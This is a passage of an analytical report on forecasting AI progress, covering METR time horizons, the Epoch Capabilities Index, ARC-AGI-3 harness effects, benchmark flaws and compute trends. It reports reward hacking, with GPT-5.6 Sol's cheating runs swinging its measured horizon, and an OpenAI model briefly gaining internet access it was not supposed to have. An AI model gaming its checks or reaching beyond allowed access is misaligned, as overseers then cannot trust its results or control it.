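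*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, included a curve of this type that reached an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025. When GPT-5 came out with an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a commenter on tdo's thread called it strong evidence against the curve and didn't expect a model with eight times that horizon to arrive that year. The commenter was right about 2025, but Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026, on a newer task suite, so the curve was off by months.

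Hilton thinks it unreasonable to put even 5% probability on a faster-than-exponential fit to METR's 50% horizons or similar recent measurements. He leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up its own development, which would be a separate reason for faster growth. He also rejects the main theoretical argument for faster-than-exponential growth. On this argument, people handle long projects with "meta-skills" such as planning and noticing mistakes, and an AI system that has learned these can use them on projects of any length, so each doubling of task length should be easier than the last.

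In its reply, the AI Futures Project concedes most of Hilton's points about the data and agrees that the data can't do much to separate the two curves. Its original forecast gave the curves equal weight for conceptual reasons. If effective compute grows steadily and the horizon grows exponentially, every doubling of the horizon takes the same multiplication of effective compute, whether from one hour to two or from ten years to twenty. The group's forecasters find that very hard to believe, because someone who can run a ten-year project would seem to need few new abilities to run a twenty-year one.

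An AI system that is better than people at everything should be able to do tasks of any length, so its horizon should be infinite. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so the forecast that AI will reason better than people in general seems to require a faster curve. The AI Futures Project gives this argument little weight because METR grades success against a fixed standard, not against people. An AI system could be better than any human at running five-year projects and still fail at most of them.

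On METR's chart, the doubling time gets shorter the later the fit begins, so the line bends upwards. This could mean that growth is accelerating continuously, or that it sped up once, around 2024, and has been exponential since. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that several measures of AI ability sped up around the time the first reasoning models came out. These models learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. That timing favours a single speed-up. So does METR's doubling time, which was no shorter in November 2026 than in January, though this evidence is thin because METR changed task suites in between.

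The faster growth could also be temporary. According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, horizons have been growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and growth will probably slow in 2026 or 2027. Developers at first used little of their computing power for reinforcement learning, so they could increase that amount much faster than their total computing power. Once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share, its computing power can grow only about as fast as the total. A doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by November 2026.

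If growth does flatten, the data so far can't show where the ceiling will be. METR points out that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. A forecaster can still test a mild slowdown. If each doubling takes 10% longer than the last, starting from 3.6 months, the horizon reaches 2,000 hours in about 26 months. For that target, the three curves give 16, 20 and 26 months, while the choice between the 3.6-month and 7-month trends moves the date by 20 months. At least up to 2028, the doubling time deserves more of a forecaster's attention than the shape of the curve.

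The argument about shapes also depends on the unit. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that AI ability has no unit like degrees Celsius, with steps of equal size. Hours measure time in equal steps, but doubling an AI system's horizon from one hour to two doesn't necessarily represent the same improvement as doubling it from 1,000 hours to 2,000. So a straight line on METR's chart is good evidence about future horizons but weaker evidence about how quickly AI is getting better at reasoning.

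### Few long tasks and estimated times

A horizon is most reliable when the suite has many tasks that the model usually completes and many that it usually fails. METR's suites now have too few tasks that the best models fail. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described TH1.1 as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models succeed at almost everything in it. When a model fails only a few tasks, those few determine where the curve crosses 50%, and METR warns that any TH1.1 measurement above 16 hours is unreliable.

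The confidence intervals were wide even before that. The interval for Opus 4.5 ran from under 2 hours to 21 hours on TH1, and from under 3 hours to 12 hours on TH1.1. The TH1.1 interval spans about two doublings, which at the fast rate equals seven to eight months of progress.

METR also had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in TH1.1 that take eight hours or more, and used estimates for the other 26. If experts consistently overestimate how long these tasks take people, the horizons of the strongest models come out too long, and the trend looks faster than it is.

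Measured times have problems too. *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* describes how METR paid its testers extra for speed or success, and counted it as a failure if a tester gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran past eight hours. METR uses only the successful times to set a task's length. If one tester in five finishes a task, in three hours, METR records a three-hour task, though most skilled people couldn't do it in eight. This makes hard tasks look shorter, which makes the AI's horizon look shorter too. The testers' unfamiliarity with the project has the opposite effect, since METR thinks its times are probably longer than an expert would need in an ordinary job. Nobody knows how far these errors cancel out.

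### Which tasks are in the suite

*WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's method to WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. Its author had language models estimate how long each problem would take a person, rather than timing people. Adjusting those estimates to match the author's own guesses on three of the problems made the horizons three to eight times shorter, which brought them close to METR's. The author thinks this agreement is probably a coincidence. After the adjustment, the horizon doubled every 5.7 months, with an interval from 4.4 to 6.8. This outside check on different tasks therefore supports exponential growth, at a rate between METR's fast and slow figures, but gives little confidence in the absolute number of hours.

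METR has found similar exponential trends outside software, but at different levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a system might complete a 40-hour programming task but fail at other work that takes a person a few minutes. METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic tests. For instance, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 agents succeeded only 35% of the time on the company's own research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

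The horizon also depends on more than how well a model thinks. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models on 43 benchmarks without letting them write out intermediate steps. Under this condition, GPT-5.5 had a 50% horizon of about three minutes, and the horizon of frontier models had doubled only about once a year since 2019. Most of the growth on METR's chart therefore seems to need models that write down their reasoning, use tools and check results as they go. People also need paper for long problems, so the ability is no less real. But a forecaster who extends METR's line is predicting longer and better-organised work more than quicker insight.

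### Scoring a model that cheats

A model can pass a test without doing the task, for example by finding the expected answers or changing the program that checks its work. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR uses language models and keyword searches to look for it in its runs. Several people then review the suspicious runs and decide whether to change the scores.

When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in June 2026, the scoring of runs in which the model cheated mattered more than anything else in the measurement. METR's estimate of the model's 50% horizon was 11 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on that scoring. Counting cheating as failure lowers the estimate, although the model might have been able to complete those tasks honestly. Counting it as success raises the estimate by crediting the model with work it never did. METR didn't consider the figures robust.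 If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach 2,000 hours in 27 months starting from the lowest estimate, 17 months from the middle one and at most 10 months from the highest.

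## Reading benchmark scores and combined indices

METR's horizons come from one organisation's tasks, mostly in software. To judge whether AI is getting better at reasoning in general, a forecaster can also look at benchmarks in dozens of other subjects. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate, and so stop being useful, within one to three years. Researchers therefore combine many benchmarks into one index.

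### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI combines results from a pool of 41 benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A model needs results on only four of them, because Epoch can compare two models that share no benchmarks through other models that overlap with both. Suppose model A scores 60% on an easy benchmark and model B scores 90%. On a harder benchmark, B scores 20% and model C scores 60%. A and C have no benchmark in common, but comparing each with B shows that C is well ahead of A.

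For each benchmark, Epoch fits a logistic curve, the same S-shape that METR uses:

> expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which a model would score 50%. The value of a sets how steeply scores rise with capability. Epoch estimates all these numbers together, choosing the values that best fit the scores it has collected.

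The curve also explains saturation. Take two invented benchmarks, both with a difficulty of 150. On the steep one (a = 0.3), a model at 160 would score 95% and a model at 170 would score 99.8%. On the shallow one (a = 0.1), they would score 73% and 88%. A few faulty questions could hide the difference between the models on the steep benchmark, but the shallow one would still separate them clearly.

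Epoch AI's index uses an arbitrary scale, set by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, from August 2025. In theory, a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. When Epoch launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon.

According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. If the five-point rule still holds, 14 points a year means a time horizon that doubles about every four months, close to METR's figure of 3.6 months. Epoch AI's earlier *Machine Learning Trends* estimated the rate since the start of 2024 at 15.5 points a year, with a 90% interval from 13 to 18.

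### Whether the public frontier sped up in 2026

These are some of the models that held the record:

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed by definition |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed by definition |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 |
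| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | autumn 2026 | 173.4 | |

The last figure comes from Mowshowitz, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, who puts Google's Gemini 4 Carbon second at 169.8.

Progress did not speed up in the first half of 2026. The record rose by 7.4 points in the six months to June, or 15 a year, close to the trend of 14. It then rose by 11 points in less than six months, a pace of more than 20 a year. On trend, the record would have reached about 168 by November, so Fable 5.2 was about five points, or four months of progress, ahead. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in late November, matched Fable, so the jump doesn't depend on one company's model.

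That is moderate evidence of faster progress since the summer. Each estimate is uncertain by about three points either way, and Epoch recalculates every model's number when it adds new results, so 173.4 may not be exactly comparable with the June figure. Epoch's analysis of the trend doesn't include Fable 5.2.

The index may also cover only part of AI's ability. In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI tested four measures for a speed-up around 2024. It found one in the ECI, METR's horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks, which all lean towards programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It found no speed-up in the fourth measure, WeirdML, which consists of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch suggests that developers haven't trained models for WeirdML's conditions, which allow five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results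 from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects to the index for the same reason it objects to hours, which is that the steps, like those of IQ, are equal only because of how people built the scale. The essay adds that people write benchmarks with current models in mind, so the speed-up in both the ECI and METR's horizons could partly come from shared flaws. This weakens claims about the exact rate of improvement more than it weakens the finding that each year's best models do better than the previous year's on a wide range of tests.

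A combined index also depends on which tests its makers include. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, published three versions of its Intelligence Index within about a week in September 2026. On the first, Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra by 66 to 61, according to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*. The company then removed GPQA Diamond, a saturated set of science questions, and added new tests, which narrowed the lead to 57 to 55. After two more additions, both models scored 53, although neither model had changed. Over the three versions, the company also raised the share of tests it keeps secret from 20% to 45%, to make memorised answers less useful.

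### ARC-AGI and reasoning on unfamiliar problems

Most benchmarks reward knowledge as well as reasoning. The software engineer François Chollet designed ARC-AGI to require as little prior knowledge as possible, so that a solver must work out each problem from scratch. He published the first version in 2019, and ARC Prize now runs the series.

| Version | What the solver has to do | How fast scores rose |
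|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Study a few pairs of coloured grids, infer the rule that turns one into the other, and apply it to a new grid | Models did badly for about five years, and OpenAI's o3 reached about 76% in December 2024. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | The same, with rules that are harder to find and combine | From low single digits to 95% in about 18 months |
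| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Play an unfamiliar game without instructions, and find out what the goal is and how the game works | From under 1% to 79% in about eight months in the standard set-up, and to 99.9% in six months in another |

The third version is the first that requires the test-taker to act. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes four abilities this version tests: exploring, building a model of the game, choosing a goal, and planning moves to reach it. Because an agent could eventually win some games by trying everything, the score also depends on how many moves the agent uses. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games, and the baseline for each level is the median number of moves among those who finished that level.

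ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of the games, but a typical person wouldn't score 100%. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates from the play records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but its estimate suggests that 62.7% may not be below an ordinary person's score.

### Why Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9%

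The harness is the software that shows the game to the model, passes on the model's moves and handles its memory. Memory matters a lot because games can last hundreds of moves.

OpenAI had looked into this after GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, scored 7.8%. It found that ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Sol could see a list of its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work the game out again each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long histories instead of cutting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

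ARC Prize now publishes results from two harnesses. Its Standard harness treats every company's model alike and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses the developer's own memory features, which for Astra means keeping its hidden reasoning and summarising long histories. Astra's scores also varied with its reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts:

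| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra with no reasoning effort in the adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the standard harness by 34 points. It also says that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. In the same harness, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%.

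The headline goes too far, though, because the model matters as well as the harness. Sol had similar memory features in OpenAI's own test and reached only 38.3% on the public games, and Astra is far ahead of Sol on either set-up. In the other direction, Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the Strands harness, against an official 30.16%. ARC Prize hasn't verified that claim, which is also an advertisement for the harness.

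The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, but the adapter seems fairer for comparing AI with people, because the human players didn't forget their thinking after each move. The adapter is also closer to what an employer would get, since OpenAI uses the same memory features in its products. ARC Prize still believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness. The highest Standard score Mowshowitz reports is Fable 5.2's 79%.

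### What the fall of each version means

On one reading, AI is becoming a general reasoner, and it therefore beats each test of general reasoning faster than the last. Astra in the adapter used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, although ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more moves than people even when it solved a game. Astra also invented a compact notation to keep track of objects and plans. The games were from a private test set, so it couldn't simply recall the solutions.

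The opposing reading is that each test is narrower than its makers intended. The best models had nearly solved ARC-AGI-1 by the time GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3. If the earlier success had shown a general ability to solve unfamiliar problems, the new games should have been easier, although the low score is partly due to a harness that didn't retain earlier information. ARC Prize itself describes the games as closed-ended, with fixed rules and goals.

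GPT-6.2 Astra provides some evidence for the narrower reading. It scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in the adapter, and that benchmark partly tests whether a model can infer an unstated goal. Yet Mowshowitz reports that the model often fails to work out what its user wants. His evidence is a collection of users' opinions, and some of those users liked the model. Still, the ability to find the goal of a puzzle game evidently doesn't guarantee the ability to interpret a colleague's vague request.

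The forecast depends on less than either side claims. Scores rose from under 1% to 79% within a year in the same kind of harness, which shows that AI can now learn a new rule-bound system quickly, as many kinds of knowledge work require. The increase doesn't show that AI can do so when the rules change or when people disagree about the goal.

### How scores mislead

A model may have seen a benchmark's problems or answers during training. OpenAI worried about this when it tested Astra on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, so it built a second version from flaws that had become known in the previous three months. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 100% on the original and 39% on the new version, while Sol fell from 78.5% to 11.5%. The newer flaws may also be harder, so memory might not explain the whole drop. Astra still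 scored far higher than Sol on the new version, so the original benchmark ranked the two models correctly but overstated how good they were.

The answer key can also be wrong. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, and a model passes when its repair passes automatic tests. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. A model could therefore get a near-perfect score only by matching the particular solutions that the tests accept. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and stopped using the benchmark.

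SWE-bench's tests also make the opposite mistake. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) cites a finding that the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that the automatic marking accepted. Maintainers care whether code is readable and fits the rest of the project, which a test of its output can't check.

Scores also depend on settings that readers rarely see. The Decoder reports that Epoch researchers found one model's score on GPQA Diamond varied between 74% and 80% depending on the configuration. On SWE-bench Verified, changing only the supporting software shifted results by up to 11%.

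Humanity's Last Exam has about 2,500 expert-written questions across many academic subjects. Its makers kept questions that the leading models of the time got wrong, so early scores were bound to be low, and part of the later rise comes from that selection rather than from better models. In September 2026, Fable 5.1 scored 65.0% with tools and GPT-6 Astra 57.2%, according to Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1*.

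It isn't always clear which model earned a score. When Fable 5's safety filters flag a question, Anthropic sends it to an older model, Opus 4.8. The Decoder reports that this happened on 9% of questions in a Humanity's Last Exam test where Fable 5 scored 53.3%. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's ranking dropped significantly when evaluators counted refusals as failures. ARC Prize declined to test Fable 5 because Anthropic's data storage rules would have exposed the benchmark's private puzzles.

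The most important bias for the forecast is in the choice of tasks. Benchmark makers prefer questions that a program can mark, and the ECI includes only benchmarks with scores between 0 and 1, which excludes rankings based on people's preferences. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Measuring what matters* reviewed language-model benchmarks and found that roughly half test abstract qualities such as "reasoning" without a clear, uncontested definition. An index can therefore rise quickly while AI improves more slowly at work that a person has to assess. Even FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, is as easy to mark as the others.

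### Training on one failure at a time

Reed thinks scores rise because developers train on what the tests measure. His title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. He quotes an account from Mechanize, a company that builds training exercises for AI, in which an engineer spends about a week on each exercise to correct a single failure in a leading model. He argues that if progress comes from thousands of such repairs, no single general intelligence is behind the rising scores.

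His wider argument has four steps:

1. Nobody gets good at most things without practice, and AI is no exception.
2. AI companies lack the material for practising most kinds of work. The internet contains plenty of writing about closing a business deal, but hardly any step-by-step records of people doing it. Code is unusual because the text is the work itself.
3. Learning more efficiently doesn't help when the relevant data doesn't exist.
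4. Simulation can't supply the data either, because success often depends on what customers or voters want, which nobody knows until they respond.

He concludes that even AI researchers working at superhuman speed inside a data centre would produce systems that look better on tests without becoming better at most work. They would first have to put their systems to use in the world, which takes time.

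WeirdML gives the argument some support, since progress didn't speed up where developers hadn't concentrated their training. Fable 5.2's uneven results also fit. It set a record on the ECI, but its score on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, fell from 62% to 60%, and it did worse than two earlier Claude models on ProgramBench, a programming benchmark. If one general ability drove every score, a large gain in it should have raised nearly all of them.

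The reply is that training also improves abilities that developers didn't aim at. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2 got much better at controlling robots, even on tasks it wasn't explicitly trained for. On RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, it scored 64.9%, against 27.6% for Fable 5.1 and 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Only Anthropic knows what the training included, and a lack of explicit training on these tasks doesn't rule out training on closely related ones, so an independent study of such transfer would be much stronger evidence than the company's claim.

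Games offer another check. Reed says a language model can write convincing strategy advice for the card game Dominion but isn't good at playing it, because it learned from commentary. OpenAI points to a user's demonstration in which GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a strategy game released after its training data ends. This is a single demonstration, but the model couldn't have learned the skill from commentary on that game. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 also suggest skill that didn't come from commentary, though OpenAI could have trained it on similar puzzle games.

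Progress on WeirdML continued at its earlier pace, so some general improvement seems to reach tests that nobody targets. The scores most likely reflect a mixture of slower general improvement and faster improvement wherever developers can build exercises and mark them automatically. Reed's argument remains strongest for work judged by customers or voters. Good results on games and simulated robots don't rebut it, because those tasks provide immediate feedback.

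## Checking whether the inputs behind the trend can keep growing

METR and Epoch AI plot their measures against model release dates, but models improve because developers spend more on training, buy better chips, gather better data and find more efficient algorithms. These inputs have grown so steadily that a trend line over time fits well. If one of them stalls, the chart won't show it until the next models come out.

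### Current growth rates

Most of the figures below come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated in November. The last comes from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025).

| Input | Growth per year | Range or earlier rate |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train leading language models | 5x since 2020 | 4x to 6x |
| Cost of training them | 3.5x | |
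| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49x since 2023 | nearly flat until mid-2024, then doubled |
| Length of training runs | 1.4x since 2020 | 1.3x to 1.5x |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5x since 2024 | about 6x in 2023 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3.5x | about 2x to 37x |

Training compute grows 5.2x a year because spending grows 3.5x a year and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much compute as it did the year before. Genewein and colleagues got a lower total mainly because they assumed that spending grows only 2.5x a year.

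Efficiency is by far the least certain figure. Whitfill and colleagues inferred it from METR's horizons by calculating how much effective compute the growth in horizons would have needed, then dividing by the measured growth in training compute. The result therefore includes the effects of better training data and anything else besides training compute that lengthened horizons. The table has no separate row for data because text and training exercises have no common unit.

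Outsiders can't check most of this for 2026 models. Epoch AI has little data on closed models released since early 2025, and the largest training run it lists is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives outside estimates of the total compute five leading developers use, not the compute behind any one model.

Anthropic's filing for its share sale in October 2026 gives a partial check on whether computing can keep growing. The company spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, 3.8 times as much as a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The outlet estimates that at least 66% went to training, research and internal use, but Anthropic doesn't disclose how it divides computing power among training, research and customers.

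### A slowdown in numbers

If compute grows 5x a year and efficiency 3x, effective compute grows 15x a year. If training budgets stopped growing, compute would rise only as fast as chips improve, about 1.5x a year, and effective compute would grow 4.5x a year.

The effect on progress depends on how capability responds to effective compute. If capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, each tenfold increase brings the same gain, and the new pace of progress is ln 4.5 / ln 15, or about 55% of the old one.

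The evidence for the logarithm comes from Whitfill and colleagues, who compared models in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Within each family, the models share the same algorithms but differ in training compute. The logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, over about four orders of magnitude. The line levelled off somewhat at the top, and they don't treat two families as decisive. If the levelling is real, a compute slowdown would slow the growth in time horizons more than the calculation implies.

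The 55% figure also depends on efficiency continuing to improve 3x a year after compute growth slows. That is doubtful because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments on the same scarce chips. In the paper's main model, efficiency growth is proportional to compute growth, so progress would fall to ln 1.5 / ln 5, or 25%, of its former pace. An appendix adds research staff to the model, which makes the slowdown smaller because their number at OpenAI has grown about 1.6x a year.

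The table applies these three assumptions to the example, and also to compute growth of 2.5x, the current rate for new chips. It gives the number of months the horizon would take to grow from 40 to 2,000 hours, which is 20 at the recent pace.

| What drives efficiency | Compute grows 2.5x a year | Compute grows 1.5x a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that slows with compute | 74% of the old pace, 27 months | 55%, 37 months |
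| Experiments and a growing staff | 62%, 33 months | 34%, 59 months |
| Experiments alone | 57%, 36 months | 25%, 81 months |

All of these leave out the possibility that AI systems do much of the research themselves, which could raise efficiency without more chips.

The recent pace of progress is also faster than this relationship predicts. In the two model families, ten times the training compute made the horizon about 2.8 times as long. At that rate, doubling the horizon every seven months requires effective compute to grow about 14x a year, close to the 15x above. Doubling it every 3.6 months would require about 160x. Either the relationship is steeper for reasoning models than for these older ones, or something outside the table has added to progress since 2024. The most likely candidates are the shift of compute into reinforcement learning and the longer time that models now spend thinking.

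### Ord's argument about running costs

Toby Ord thinks the gains from reinforcement learning are expensive and will fade. As Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) summarises his reasoning, reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model to make good use of longer answers, so a developer gets the benefit only by paying for a longer answer every time someone uses the model. Ord estimates that matching the gain from 100 times more inference (the computing that runs a finished model) takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.

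In early 2026, he thought developers could still scale up reinforcement learning about 100-fold, by bringing it up to the size of the first training stage and then going ten times beyond that. He estimated that this would help about as much as a 10-fold increase in inference. He therefore expected only slight slowing in 2026 and appreciable slowing from 2027.

Ord also argues that the dollar cost of having agents do long tasks may be growing faster than the length of those tasks, as *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* describes. METR's time horizon doesn't include cost, so it could keep doubling while the longest tasks became too expensive for most employers to automate.

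Epoch AI replies that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls fast, and that the data on reinforcement learning is thin. Anthropic claims in its filing that Opus 5.5 cut the cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. The two positions are compatible because the newest abilities can get more expensive each year while last year's get cheaper. In that case, employers would automate a kind of work some time after AI first became able to do it.

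### Chips, power and money

OpenAI's computing power grew about 4x a year through 2025, while the world's stock of AI computing power grew about 3x, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A company can grow this much faster than the total only while its share is small. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 15–20% of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025. If they start from 20% and grow 4x a year while the total grows 3x, they will have about 80% within five years.

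After that they could grow only as fast as chip production. Sustaining growth of 4x a year would then require the world to more than double its AI investment every year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks that is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

Epoch AI estimates that training runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, and that developers will reach that length around 2027. If runs then stopped getting longer and developers didn't compensate with more chips, growth in training compute would slow from 5x to about 3.6x a year.

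Money can't remove every physical delay. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus lists slow power connections and chip shortages among the company's risks. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, nearly all of which is made by three companies, so more chip factories won't help unless memory production grows too. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that in October Microsoft cut its planned 2026 spending from $175 billion to $170 billion because suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

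Investment is still growing quickly, though. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and plan to spend $720–740 billion over the full year. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports a Bank of America estimate of up to $1,163 billion for 2027, about 1.6 times the 2026 total. With chips improving 1.49x a year, that would buy about 2.4 times as much new computing power as in 2026. The top of the 2027 estimate is therefore much closer to the table's 2.5x column than to its 1.5x column.

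It is less clear whether the companies can pay for such growth beyond 2027. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, fell 70% in a year to $62 billion. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that even these very profitable firms can no longer fund the spending from their own earnings. Anthropic's five largest computing deals would cost about $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver, more than twice its annual revenue at the second-quarter pace. Its revenue for the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier, and growth has barely begun to slow, so the deals aren't absurd, but they rely on that growth continuing.

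### Erdil's question about which trend to extend

Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, argued for multi-decade timelines in 2025. No benchmark measures AI's ability to automate remote work, so he asked which trend a forecaster should extend. Labour's share of the US economy has changed so little that extending it gives a date a century or more away. He thinks people actually extend their sense of how impressive AI has become, and nobody knows how impressive it must be to do most remote jobs.

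He preferred to use revenue. Americans earn about $7.4 trillion a year in jobs that people can do from home, and he scaled this to roughly $20 trillion worldwide. At its past growth rate, Nvidia's revenue would reach that figure in seven or eight years. He expected growth to slow, as it did for internet companies after 2000, and gave a median of about 20 years for fully automating remote work, with a 30% chance that it would take ten.

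Nvidia's revenue measures what companies pay for chips, however, and they could overspend for years on chips that automate little. One piece of Erdil's evidence has also weakened. He noted that AI revenue per chip hadn't grown since ChatGPT appeared, even though the models had improved enormously. At Anthropic, revenue per dollar of computing rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. That is one company in an exceptional year, but under his argument such a rise shouldn't have come until AI had automated much more of the economy. His question is still a good one, because nobody has shown how to convert a time horizon or an ECI score into a share of jobs.

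### The record of predicted slowdowns

Predictions of a slowdown have so far come too early. METR wrote in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) that limits on compute would slow the growth of horizons somewhat, but that training models as agents would probably speed it up. Horizons then grew about twice as fast as the original trend. The mild slowdown Ord predicted for 2026 hasn't appeared in METR's horizons or the ECI. After 2023, growth in new chip capacity fell from 6x to 2.5x a year, but the ECI rose faster.

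Whitfill and colleagues forecast a one-month horizon in 2029 if compute growth stayed on trend, and in 2033 under OpenAI's spending projections. Even METR's old seven-month trend now points to about the end of 2027. But OpenAI's projections had compute growing at nearly its old rate until about 2028, so the predicted slowdown isn't due yet. The failed forecasts are therefore good evidence against sceptics who expected a halt by now, but much weaker evidence against the argument that chip supply will slow growth.

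### Deliberate slowing

Companies or governments could also choose to slow AI down even when the money and chips are available. OpenAI halted training of its most capable models in September 2026 after one of them briefly gained internet access it wasn't supposed to have. It resumed training on 1 October, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the first stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller research projects are continuing, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

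Calls for wider action grew over the same months. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace in September. Amodei now wants a federal law that would require risk assessments before each new training run and let a regulator block dangerous releases. OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people an AI system could become, which would directly affect any forecast of superhuman reasoning. Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic itself is still racing towards superintelligence.

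The pauses so far have been short. A six-week delay at every company would push back the 2,000-hour horizon by six weeks, which is about 0.4 of a doubling at a doubling time of 3.6 months. Flat training budgets would push it back by 17 to 61 months, as the table above shows. A law that capped training could delay it by a similar amount.

Forecasters often state their dates "assuming no slowdown" because it is hard to predict political decisions from data on chips and algorithms. The condition also keeps the forecast useful to people deciding whether to slow down, who need to know what happens if they don't. The forecast may even serve as a warning that prompts a slowdown, which would make its date wrong.

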